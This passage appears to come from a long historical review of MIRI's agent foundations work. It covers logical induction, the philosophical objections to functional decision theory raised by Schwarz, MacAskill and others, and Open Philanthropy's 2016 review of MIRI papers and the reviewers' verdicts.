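The theorems also don't guarantee that these conditional probabilities are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that non-modular elliptic curves exist. Since the proof appeared in 1994, the strictly logical answer is that everything follows, including 1 = 2. The first answer seems more reasonable, and a logical inductor may well give something like it while the proof is still far off. But its price for the theorem being false tends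 to 0, so the conditional probability is a ratio of two prices that both tend to 0, and the logical induction criterion doesn't ensure that this ratio is reasonable.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore listed the question as open, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* repeated in 2017 that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs of this kind. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still counted logical counterfactuals among the major open problems of decision theory. Logical induction gave agents a way to be uncertain about their own decisions, but it did not supply the graph that FDT needs.

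## Do the philosophers' objections to functional decision theory succeed?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz (2018) later published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he denies that the journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares for being outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than one paper in twenty, and he thought this one could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision.

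Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, but he didn't count that against publication, because published arguments rarely convince him either. He judges a paper by whether it makes a significant point, is clearly written, places itself correctly in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one made a significant point but fell short on the other three.

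### What a publishable version needed

Schwarz wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to stop switching between two formulations of their rule. In much of their paper, FDT seems to differ from CDT only about what would happen if the agent took one box. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the right-hand one is empty. In ordinary English, someone who took only that box would get nothing, but on this reading FDT implies that they would get a million dollars. Elsewhere the paper asks instead what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Similarly, in the blackmail case, FDT favours refusing because, if it recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably never write, and the agent would then have nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised them to keep the second formulation and drop every claim about what would happen if the agent performed the act.

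Schwarz also asked Yudkowsky and Soares to withdraw or defend their claim that they could easily adapt James Joyce's representation theorem for CDT to support FDT. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic constraints acts as if maximising expected utility, and they are a large part of the case for the standard theories. Schwarz points out that Joyce assumes an agent who supposes an act also supposes that the act occurs, which fails in the blackmail case.

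The paper also needed to discuss its predecessors. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* start from similar cases and reach similar conclusions, but the version Schwarz refereed mentioned neither.

Finally, Schwarz thought the criticisms of CDT and EDT mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, the charge that an EDT agent certain of its own choice has to divide by zero assumes that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero can't be defined, and many theorists have argued that they can. Schwarz also rejected the claim that CDT agents have to imagine an impossible situation in which their act changes but their decision function doesn't. In his view, someone who wonders what would happen if they took one box imagines a situation in which their decision function outputs "one box". If he is right, FDT's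 defenders can't justify their own use of logical counterfactuals by saying that CDT needs them too.

### A version that passed peer review

A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), did better. Published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, it defends FDT mainly through cases in which an agent's confidence about its own choice undermines that choice. An earlier draft cites Gauthier and discusses recent versions of CDT, including Joyce's, at length.

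In that draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent facing Death, a perfect predictor, values its life at $1,000 and can flee from Damascus to Aleppo for $1. Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident that it will stay, and so 90 percent confident that Death is in Damascus. By CDT's calculation, staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Fleeing looks better, but an agent inclined to flee should expect Death in Aleppo. Joyce's remedy again settles the agent at 50.05 percent confidence that it will stay, after which it may do either. A CDT agent that chooses at random with these odds dies either way, and almost half the time it also pays $1 to flee.

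Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT ignores a kind of dependence that matters to the choice. They then add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus, to produce a case in which the best act is causally dominated, meaning that some other act has better results wherever Death is. For illustration, suppose that Death treats people he catches on the mountain leniently, so that being caught there is worth $500. The payoffs could be:

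| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 | $999 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | $999 | $500 |

Staying is better than climbing in every column, so a CDT agent never climbs. An FDT agent does climb, because Death is always where the agent goes and so the only results that occur are $0 for staying, −$1 for fleeing and $500 for climbing.

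The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so a philosopher who takes both boxes there can consistently refuse to climb here. Levinstein and Soares relied on people's intuitions being less divided about Death than about boxes of money. Schwarz had already reported that most defenders of CDT don't think it gives the wrong answer in such cases.

Levinstein and Soares also made a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares about how complete FDT is. They said a full statement of the theory would need an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar, and they left both to future work.

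### Two theories in one

FDT departs from CDT in two separate ways, and distinguishing them makes the objections to FDT easier to judge. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable in a causal graph a parent node for the rule that governs it. For the agent's act, this is the agent's decision rule. A CDT agent intervenes on the act and conditions on its observations. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule and does not condition on its observations, a property called updatelessness. It also treats the rules of its copies as logical consequences of its own.

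Updatelessness alone explains why an FDT agent takes one box when it can see the money in both. A version of CDT that chose rules without conditioning on observations would do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, cooperation depends on the logical link between the twins. Someone can therefore accept updatelessness and reject FDT's treatment of logical links, or the reverse. The best-known counterexample to FDT challenges updatelessness.

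### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, asks what an agent should do when it knows the outcome of each option. In his example, Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but it costs $100 to take.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put no bomb there if she predicted Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. It will never again meet another agent or face a choice that anyone has predicted, so it has no reputation to protect.

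CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the Left box, even though it contains the bomb. If the agent's function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly output "Left" too, in which case the box would have been empty. An agent that would take Left in this situation has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, while an agent that would take Right loses $100 for certain. Left has the higher expected value unless the agent would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid the death.

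MacAskill thinks this is worse than any recommendation of CDT or EDT. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of its situation and of the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates this principle. Schwarz makes the same complaint about a case in which a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. An FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, even though it is already being blackmailed.

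Abram Demski defends the recommendation to take Left in a reply beneath MacAskill's essay. He starts from the probabilities the problem specifies before the agent sees anything, under which an agent that takes Left will almost always find an empty box. In his view, complaining about the rare case with the bomb is like a gambler complaining about a trillion-trillion-to-one bet after losing it. He also argues that a decision problem should come with a way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure.

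MacAskill had objected to this standard by imagining someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred the hummus. The original probabilities favour avocado, but the person should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that his standard applies to whole policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. The policy "choose whichever turns out to taste better" does best by the original probabilities, so the person takes the hummus. In most problems, following the best policy and updating on the evidence lead to the same act, but they lead to different acts when the policy itself affects what the agent will observe, as in Bomb.

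The sandwich reply works, but the comparison with the gambler is weaker. The gambler's bet is over and the money can't be recovered, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save its life for $100. Demski shows that FDT's advice follows from a coherent standard, but that gives someone who rejects the standard no reason to change their mind.

Another reply beneath the essay points out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it saw an empty Left box, its choice shows only what the agent does when there is no bomb, and an FDT agent can take Left in that case and Right when it sees the bomb. The counterexample therefore needs a simulation that also sees a bomb. But then the agent can't tell by looking whether it is the real person or the simulation. If it cares only about itself, it should take Right, because taking Left would kill it if it is real, and taking Right does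 it no harm if it is simulated. Updateless decision theory, the close relative of FDT that these replies mostly discuss, cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in a history as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for a theory of human choice but not for designing AI systems, since designers have no reason to give them selfish values.

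### Which systems compute the same function?

Another objection concerns the link between an agent and its copies. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same function if people there use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical objects here and that which function each computes is a matter of interpretation. An FDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem would then depend on an arbitrary decision about how to interpret the predictor's machinery.

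Looser accounts of computation make the problem worse, because under most of them a single physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the structure of an agent's decision function, an FDT agent choosing between boxes would have to consider how its choice changed the economy.

A proposal published in July 2026 is meant to avoid the question. An agent starts from what CDT recommends, then looks for translations between its own decision process and other processes in the world. It uses only translations that it can check and that it gains by using. Swapping the signs is a simple translation, so the foreign calculator poses no difficulty. Nobody has found a usable translation between a person's decisions and the US economy, so the agent ignores that possibility. This removes the absurd results, but what the agent should do now depends on which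 translations it can find. Two agents in the same situation may therefore get different advice, and the theory no longer gives a single standard for both.

MacAskill also argues that a predictor rarely needs to compute the agent's decision function. For example, a predictor might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Such a predictor can easily be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. But the agent's act is then the only thing that depends on its decision function, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that FDT gives the same advice as CDT in such cases. An FDT agent would therefore take both boxes in most realistic versions of the problem that motivated the theory.

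Demski is willing to accept this for weak predictors. How serious a concession this is depends on why someone wanted to take one box. Someone who wanted to because people who take one box leave richer has the same reason in the Scots' case, and FDT ignores it. Someone who wanted to because the prediction responds to the agent's own reasoning has no such reason here, because the predictor looks only at nationality.

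MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that begins with a physical trait that happens to affect both the choice and the money, and ends with a full predictor. He objects that somewhere in the series a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice. Demski replies that any theory that maximises expected value switches its advice at some threshold.

The agent can also reason gradually, by assigning a probability q to the prediction depending on its function. Suppose that if the prediction does depend on it, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Taking one box then gains q × 0.98 × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the agent should do it if q is above about one in a thousand. Because q can rise smoothly as the cases change, the expected gain from taking one box doesn't jump. But this helps only if there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on the agent's function, and MacAskill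 used his calculator example to argue that there is none.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Even if it is clear which systems compute the agent's function, the agent still has to suppose that the function returns something other than what it actually returns. Schwarz gives three reasons to think this is harder than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from an impossible supposition, and such a supposition implies every statement. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would have to conclude that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty and also that it would leave a million dollars in it.

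Schwarz also doubts that the resulting beliefs would obey the rules of probability, because the agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes something that contradicts them. Demski replies that logical induction largely resolves this worry, though he agrees that it doesn't yet define the suppositions FDT needs.

The remaining difficulty is deciding what else changes when an agent imagines FDT making a different recommendation in one problem. It is unclear whether FDT's recommendation in a second, unrelated problem should stay the same. If it changes too, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

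The most detailed help for FDT has come from Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher who favours CDT. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can refer to a particular mathematical function, whose output couldn't have been different, or to whatever algorithm I happen to run, which could have been a different one. On the second reading, an agent that falsely supposes its algorithm recommends one box is still supposing something possible. Kocurek argues that this is enough to get the recommendations FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion in his report.

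Kocurek does not check the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, which looks harder than the cases he does check. If an agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who examined it would have noticed, but its twin might still have run the old one. To conclude that it should cooperate, the agent must also assume that the twin's algorithm would have changed too.

Kocurek's reading also requires the agent to be unsure which algorithm it runs. Most people are, but an AI system with access to its own code may not be, and MIRI was developing a decision theory for artificial agents. For agents that know their algorithm, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. To work out what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159, one can look for a reasonable reinterpretation of the symbols that makes the equation true, then see what else is true under it.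 The theorist's own logic doesn't change, so the agent's beliefs can still obey the rules of probability. But there are a great many reinterpretations, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context. Kocurek concludes that FDT's defenders can solve the problem, but that the best way to do so is still open.

### The best disposition or the best act?

Another objection, from MacAskill, is that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a standard for which acts are rational from a procedure that it would be good to follow. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only of checkmate. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as standards for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over its life, and then call an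 act rational if it conforms to that procedure.

MacAskill thinks we can have both answers without a new theory. He proposes using CDT to evaluate anything an agent might choose or be, including acts, characters and rules. By this standard, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the rational act, but a cooperative character may still be the best one to have if other people can tell who is cooperative and treat them accordingly.

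Schwarz would get the same behaviour another way, by changing what the agent wants. If each twin cares about the other's prison sentence as much as its own, staying silent is the better act. An agent too proud to pay a blackmailer will refuse even if it follows CDT. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never come up.

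Demski replies that the question of which procedure to adopt can't be separated from the question of how to act. CDT and EDT agents that could choose a procedure for later problems would, in many of the disputed cases, choose FDT over their own theory, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT. He considers a theory of rationality defective if its followers would want to replace it. MacAskill's own distinction weakens this argument, because people may meet a standard for acts better if they stop thinking about it. A utilitarian, for example, may consistently advise someone to follow simple moral rules.

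The objection matters less for MIRI's purpose than for the claim that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. People who build an AI system have to choose its decision procedure, so they face the question that MacAskill says Yudkowsky and Soares answered. MacAskill expects the answer to be messy, to depend on what the world is like and how much computation is available to the system, and not to look much like any of the three theories.

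In another of Schwarz's cases, FDT doesn't give the agent the best disposition either. Someone is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person miserable, but the person values existing, even miserably. The person's father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT, so if FDT recommended not having children, the person would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having them, and the person ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent in the same position.

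A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the story implies an endless line of ancestors who each had children for the same reason, and that nobody in the story would exist if one of them hadn't. This is a problem if every ancestor's choice is certain to match the agent's, but Schwarz replies that he meant the link to be only probable, so the situation is possible. His comparison depends on what one holds fixed. A CDT agent does better if its father followed FDT, but a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably not have been born. The case still shows that FDT can sacrifice an agent's interests to a pattern that includes other people's choices. That makes it hard to defend FDT simply on the grounds that following it is best for the individual.

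Writers on the forum LessWrong returned to the dispute in June and July 2026, after a new attack on FDT there repeated many of these objections. One reply, posted on 8 July, treats FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that an agent who could commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. The reply suggests making one general commitment now, to do in every later situation whatever it would have been best to have committed to in advance. Someone who keeps this commitment takes the box with the bomb, and a defender of the commitment can grant that the act itself is irrational.

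This concedes most of what MacAskill wanted and keeps FDT's practical advice, but only for those who made the commitment. The theory gives anyone else no reason to take the bomb, and it is uncertain whether a person could keep the commitment when their life is at stake. A designer may be able to build a machine that keeps its commitments. But working out which commitment would have been best still requires an account of how copies and predictors would have responded, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains.

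### Who chose the problems?

FDT's defenders say it earns more than its rivals, but whether it does depends on which problems count. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that "depends" means something different in each of the three theories. EDT's defenders will read it as evidential dependence, and by that measure EDT often wins. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. FDT comes out ahead only on a reading of "depends" made to fit it.

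Schwarz later describes a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon gives the million to agents disposed to take both boxes. He sees no relevant difference between the two demons, since each rewards a disposition.

FDT can handle some versions of this objection. If the demon rewards taking both boxes in the problem the agent faces, an FDT agent will calculate this and take both. If the demon instead rewards what the agent would do in the original problem, Yudkowsky and Soares can call the case unfair, because the outcome depends on behaviour somewhere else. But this reply relies on a notion of fairness that still lacks a precise definition. How well agents do over a lifetime will depend on which demons they meet. MacAskill makes the same point with a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, in which he would want his child to follow any other theory.

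Demski concedes that the paper should have given a setting in which fairness has an exact meaning, and he suggests one. In it, a decision problem is a tree whose branches are chance events and the agent's moves. The agent chooses a policy for the whole tree, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value from the root. Updateless decision theory recommends that policy even if some of its moves are bad for an agent who has reached a particular branch.

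This makes the claim about earnings precise, and true for problems of this kind. But the claim is also nearly true by definition, because it assumes scoring from the root, which a CDT agent who has already seen the bomb rejects. According to Demski, the setting doesn't cover games with several players or logical uncertainty, so it leaves out the twin prisoner's dilemma and most of what was new in FDT.

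### The theory's standing among philosophers

These objections don't show that FDT is incoherent. Bomb and the blackmail cases suggest that a person can reject its updatelessness without making a mistake. The objections about functions are more damaging, because until someone can say which systems depend on the agent's function and how, FDT gives definite advice only where the dependence is obvious. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this gap themselves, but they presented FDT in their title and main claims as a finished replacement for CDT and EDT. It would be fairer to say that the paper found new puzzles about agents that others can copy or predict, and proposed one way to think about them. Demski says the vagueness was partly deliberate, since he understands FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories from MIRI.

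Finding good puzzles is an achievement in philosophy. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the work was a real step forward in philosophical decision theory. Schwarz, who rejects FDT, agrees that its cases raise an important issue.

Little academic work discusses FDT by name. Work from 2020 on includes a journal article by Levinstein and Soares, which defends the theory, and a paper in conference proceedings by Kocurek, who tries to repair it on behalf of people he disagrees with. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT precisely without arguing that it is right. They propose thinking of it as a kind of CDT that chooses rules and uses a logical notion of cause, which would make it less of a rival to the standard theory than Yudkowsky and Soares claimed. A CDT agent can in principle learn the model it needs from randomised experiments, and an EDT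 agent can do so by observing similar agents, but MacDermott and colleagues leave open how an FDT agent could learn its own.

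## How did mathematicians, reviewers and funders receive the work?

Mathematicians received logical induction more favorably than philosophers received functional decision theory. Garrabrant and colleagues posted the logical induction paper on 12 September 2016, and within a month two blogs popular with mathematicians and computer scientists had recommended it. That year the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research unusually carefully and had strong reservations about it, but still gave MIRI more than $14 million over the next four years. MIRI stopped supporting the work in 2024.

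### Two blogs

Qiaochu Yuan's (2016) post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, on the mathematics, physics and philosophy group blog The n-Category Café, explained the betting criterion and expressed the hope that mathematicians would pay more attention to it. Mathematicians often argue about unproved claims as if chance were involved. For example, it is reasonable to give a very large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime if one knows nothing else about it. Boklan and Conway argued probabilistically that there are no Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) beyond those already known. Yuan speculated that logical induction might help explain such arguments.

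David Corfield, who had written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, thought the paper left out one of the most interesting questions. He gave the example of someone who is 50 percent sure of a formula they have worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area but not that the formula agreed with it. If they thought there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, their confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

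Mathematicians also reason from broader resemblances. Corfield quoted John Morgan's account of the Poincaré conjecture. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a more general conjecture, and evidence for the general conjecture then convinced them of both. Corfield wanted to know what makes such beliefs reasonable, and he noted that the logical induction algorithm can't focus its computation on a particular question.

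Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a program can efficiently list hard questions about one kind of object alongside matching questions about another, and the answers usually agree, the inductor's prices for each pair will come to agree too, except where it can do better by distinguishing the two questions. He also argued that if a polynomial-time program could copy the mental procedure behind mathematicians' hunches, a trader could use that program, and the inductor would then have to forecast at least as well as the mathematicians.

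Mike Shulman, another commenter, found the first answer interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies can be written as matched lists of statements. The second answer has the theory's usual weakness, because the inductor may take arbitrarily long to catch up with the mathematicians.

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a Bayesian version of complexity theory, but said it didn't yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses. In the last comment in the thread, Soares replied that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality and asked Baez which direction he would like to see it take.

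The other recommendation came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) called the paper sophisticated and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers. Only two of the first 27 comments on his post discussed the paper, and many of the others were about the American election.

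One of those two comments, by Matt Leifer, argued that the paper solves a problem that doesn't exist. Under the Dutch book argument, a reasoner must avoid bets that are certain to lose, but Leifer thinks it should have to avoid only bets it believes are certain to lose. Mathematicians can then bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, even if it is a theorem. He accepted that this damages the usual mathematics of probability. For example, the probabilities of two exclusive claims have to add up only if the reasoner believes they are exclusive.

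Leifer's reading removes the contradiction, much as Hacking's rule did in 1967, but it doesn't explain why 10 percent is a better probability than 60 percent for a particular value of an unknown digit of pi. Leifer wouldn't expect a theory to explain this, because he thinks no pattern of inductive reasoning is compulsory for every rational agent. A commenter, Corey, replied that people who want to prove an AI system safe need probabilities for statements in a formal system. They therefore have a use for a standard for choosing those probabilities, though Leifer doesn't need one.

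In the autumn of 2016, MIRI's staff said they were submitting the logical induction paper to journals. The full version, about 130 pages long, circulates as a preprint that Garrabrant and colleagues last revised in December 2020. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gave a short account in 2017. Later researchers have built on logical induction, but some of them had ties to MIRI. Abram Demski, who co-authored the 2023 theory that extends it from beliefs to choices, was on MIRI's agent foundations team.

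### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its staff had found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, because much of it belonged to no academic field and few people had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

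- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a method that lets a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs;
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms;
- *Inductive Coherence*, the method for respecting logical relations between sentences;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, the method for matching frequencies when answers arrive late;
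- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

For this sample, Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, to judge what one more researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that MIRI had written with Paul Christiano, such as *Reflective Oracles*, because he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. MIRI also proposed the 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem, which a leading conference on uncertainty in AI had accepted, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

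Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) Each of the first four papers was read by two of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each of the four papers got two outside reviews except the one on HOL, because reviewers with the right background were hard to find.

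Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. Daniel Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of the result and wrote reviews of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The outside reviewers therefore saw none of the program's three best-known results. They read two of the steps toward logical induction but nothing on reflective oracles, and functional decision theory appeared only the following year. Their reviews are good evidence about the work of MIRI's newer staff in 2015 and early 2016, but much weaker evidence about the program's best work.

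### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. They cover every paper except Kosoy's draft, which had not been published.

The paper on HOL did best. HOL is a formal logic that computer scientists use to check proofs by machine. As with Vingean reflection in MIRI's agenda, Gödel's theorem prevents a program from simply trusting a new version of itself that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that certain enormous sets exist. If n such assumptions are enough to prove a claim inside the system, then n + 1 are enough to conclude that the claim is true. The program can therefore trust a chain of successors of any length, provided its designers fix the length in advance.

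The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and didn't seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL.

Both advisers who read the paper doubted that it would matter for safety. One expected advanced AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics. That adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research. The other thought people would probably have to train systems to reason well and test their reliability by experiment. This second adviser still rated the work about as promising as other safety research, because most such research depends on speculative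 assumptions.

*Inductive Coherence* got a cooler response. One outside reviewer, who worked on decisions under computational limits, found the problem interesting but the paper's approach unhelpful. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and someone who had to act after a short time couldn't tell how far the current probability was from its final value. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but lacked "real computer science sensibilities". The other outside reviewer wanted a natural example in which the method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't.

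The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* objected that it confuses strength with safety. In the adviser's view, a system can miss a pattern and still be perfectly safe if its level of uncertainty is appropriate, but a system that meets the paper's standard may, at any finite time, assign complete certainty to something it hasn't proved. The adviser preferred research on faults in existing systems. Q-learning, a popular way of training programs by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had found a correction that also improved the performance of modern systems.

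The same adviser thought the paper's theorems might be less interesting than the fact that MIRI had another notion of good reasoning and was finding it hard to combine with the paper's. Garrabrant and colleagues had by then combined the two, but the published reviews did not mention this.

*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worst. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument, because the paper's proofs were faulty. One proof, for example, uses an inequality that limits the probability that a certain sum exceeds a number M. The inequality holds only if M is fixed in advance, but the proof applies it to a random quantity. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired.

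This reviewer also thought the whole approach was close to self-defeating, because the paper assumes unlimited computing power to answer a question that arises only because computing power is limited. An adviser who read the paper thought that logical uncertainty was worth studying, but that the paper did little to address it.

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the HOL paper and *Optimal Predictors*, which received very mixed reviews. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers mostly did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

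The staff called their judgement on relevance particularly tentative. Some advisers thought a version of the research could have significant value if someone pursued it effectively. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Dewey published his own view of the agenda's prospects the following year.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year. Many of its reasons for giving had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had written at length about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did. It had helped bring other researchers into the field, and its staff had spent far more time on the review than charities usually do. Open Philanthropy also thought its own technical assessment might be wrong. But it complained that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically and so made mainstream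 researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

### Forecasts made before the reviews

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had asked MIRI in advance what it expected the reviewers to think. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published his forecasts along with his replies. His percentages for the outside reviewers were as follows:

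| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25 | 35 | 40 | Very mixed reviews, not published |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 | 60 | 20 | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10 | 65 | 25 | One very favourable review |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8 | 57 | 35 | Two negative reviews, one of which found errors in the proofs |
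| Grain of truth paper | 40 or more | – | – | Not reviewed |

If these are forecasts for each paper as a whole, Soares expected 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.63 good verdicts from the four papers that went out for review. There was one clear success, so he was right about the general level. He also predicted some of the complaints, including that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would recommend standard simplifications from online learning. One reviewer did recommend a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's example, in which claims come in blocks that are all true or all false.

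The HOL paper received praise, although he had expected most reviewers not to understand it and a few to think it attempted the impossible. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He later granted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was "a bit lax", and its co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications that filled the gaps the reviewer pointed out.

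MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research. But a group whose papers were modest would have made the same prediction, so the prediction's accuracy doesn't show that reviewers overlooked anything. Beckstead had invited Soares to suggest a better test, but Soares suggested none in the published version of his reply.

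### Soares's replies

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He found neither of the two logical uncertainty papers particularly compelling on its own. He thought the interesting discovery, which led to logical induction, was that their methods didn't fit together. He had thought of the papers as a single result, but different people reviewed them separately. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, and he thought the hard part had been recognizing that there were two distinct abilities. Reviewers couldn't easily judge how hard that was, because a distinction often looks obvious once someone has drawn it.

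He answered the complaint about running times by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress compared with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. He also denied that MIRI expected AI systems to be theorem provers, and said logic was the best available tool for making precise statements about what programs do. He rejected the claim that heuristics make the theory irrelevant, because an approximation to a method that fails will probably fail too.

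On the adviser's example of Q-learning, he agreed that such research was valuable but thought that the machine learning community would do it anyway.

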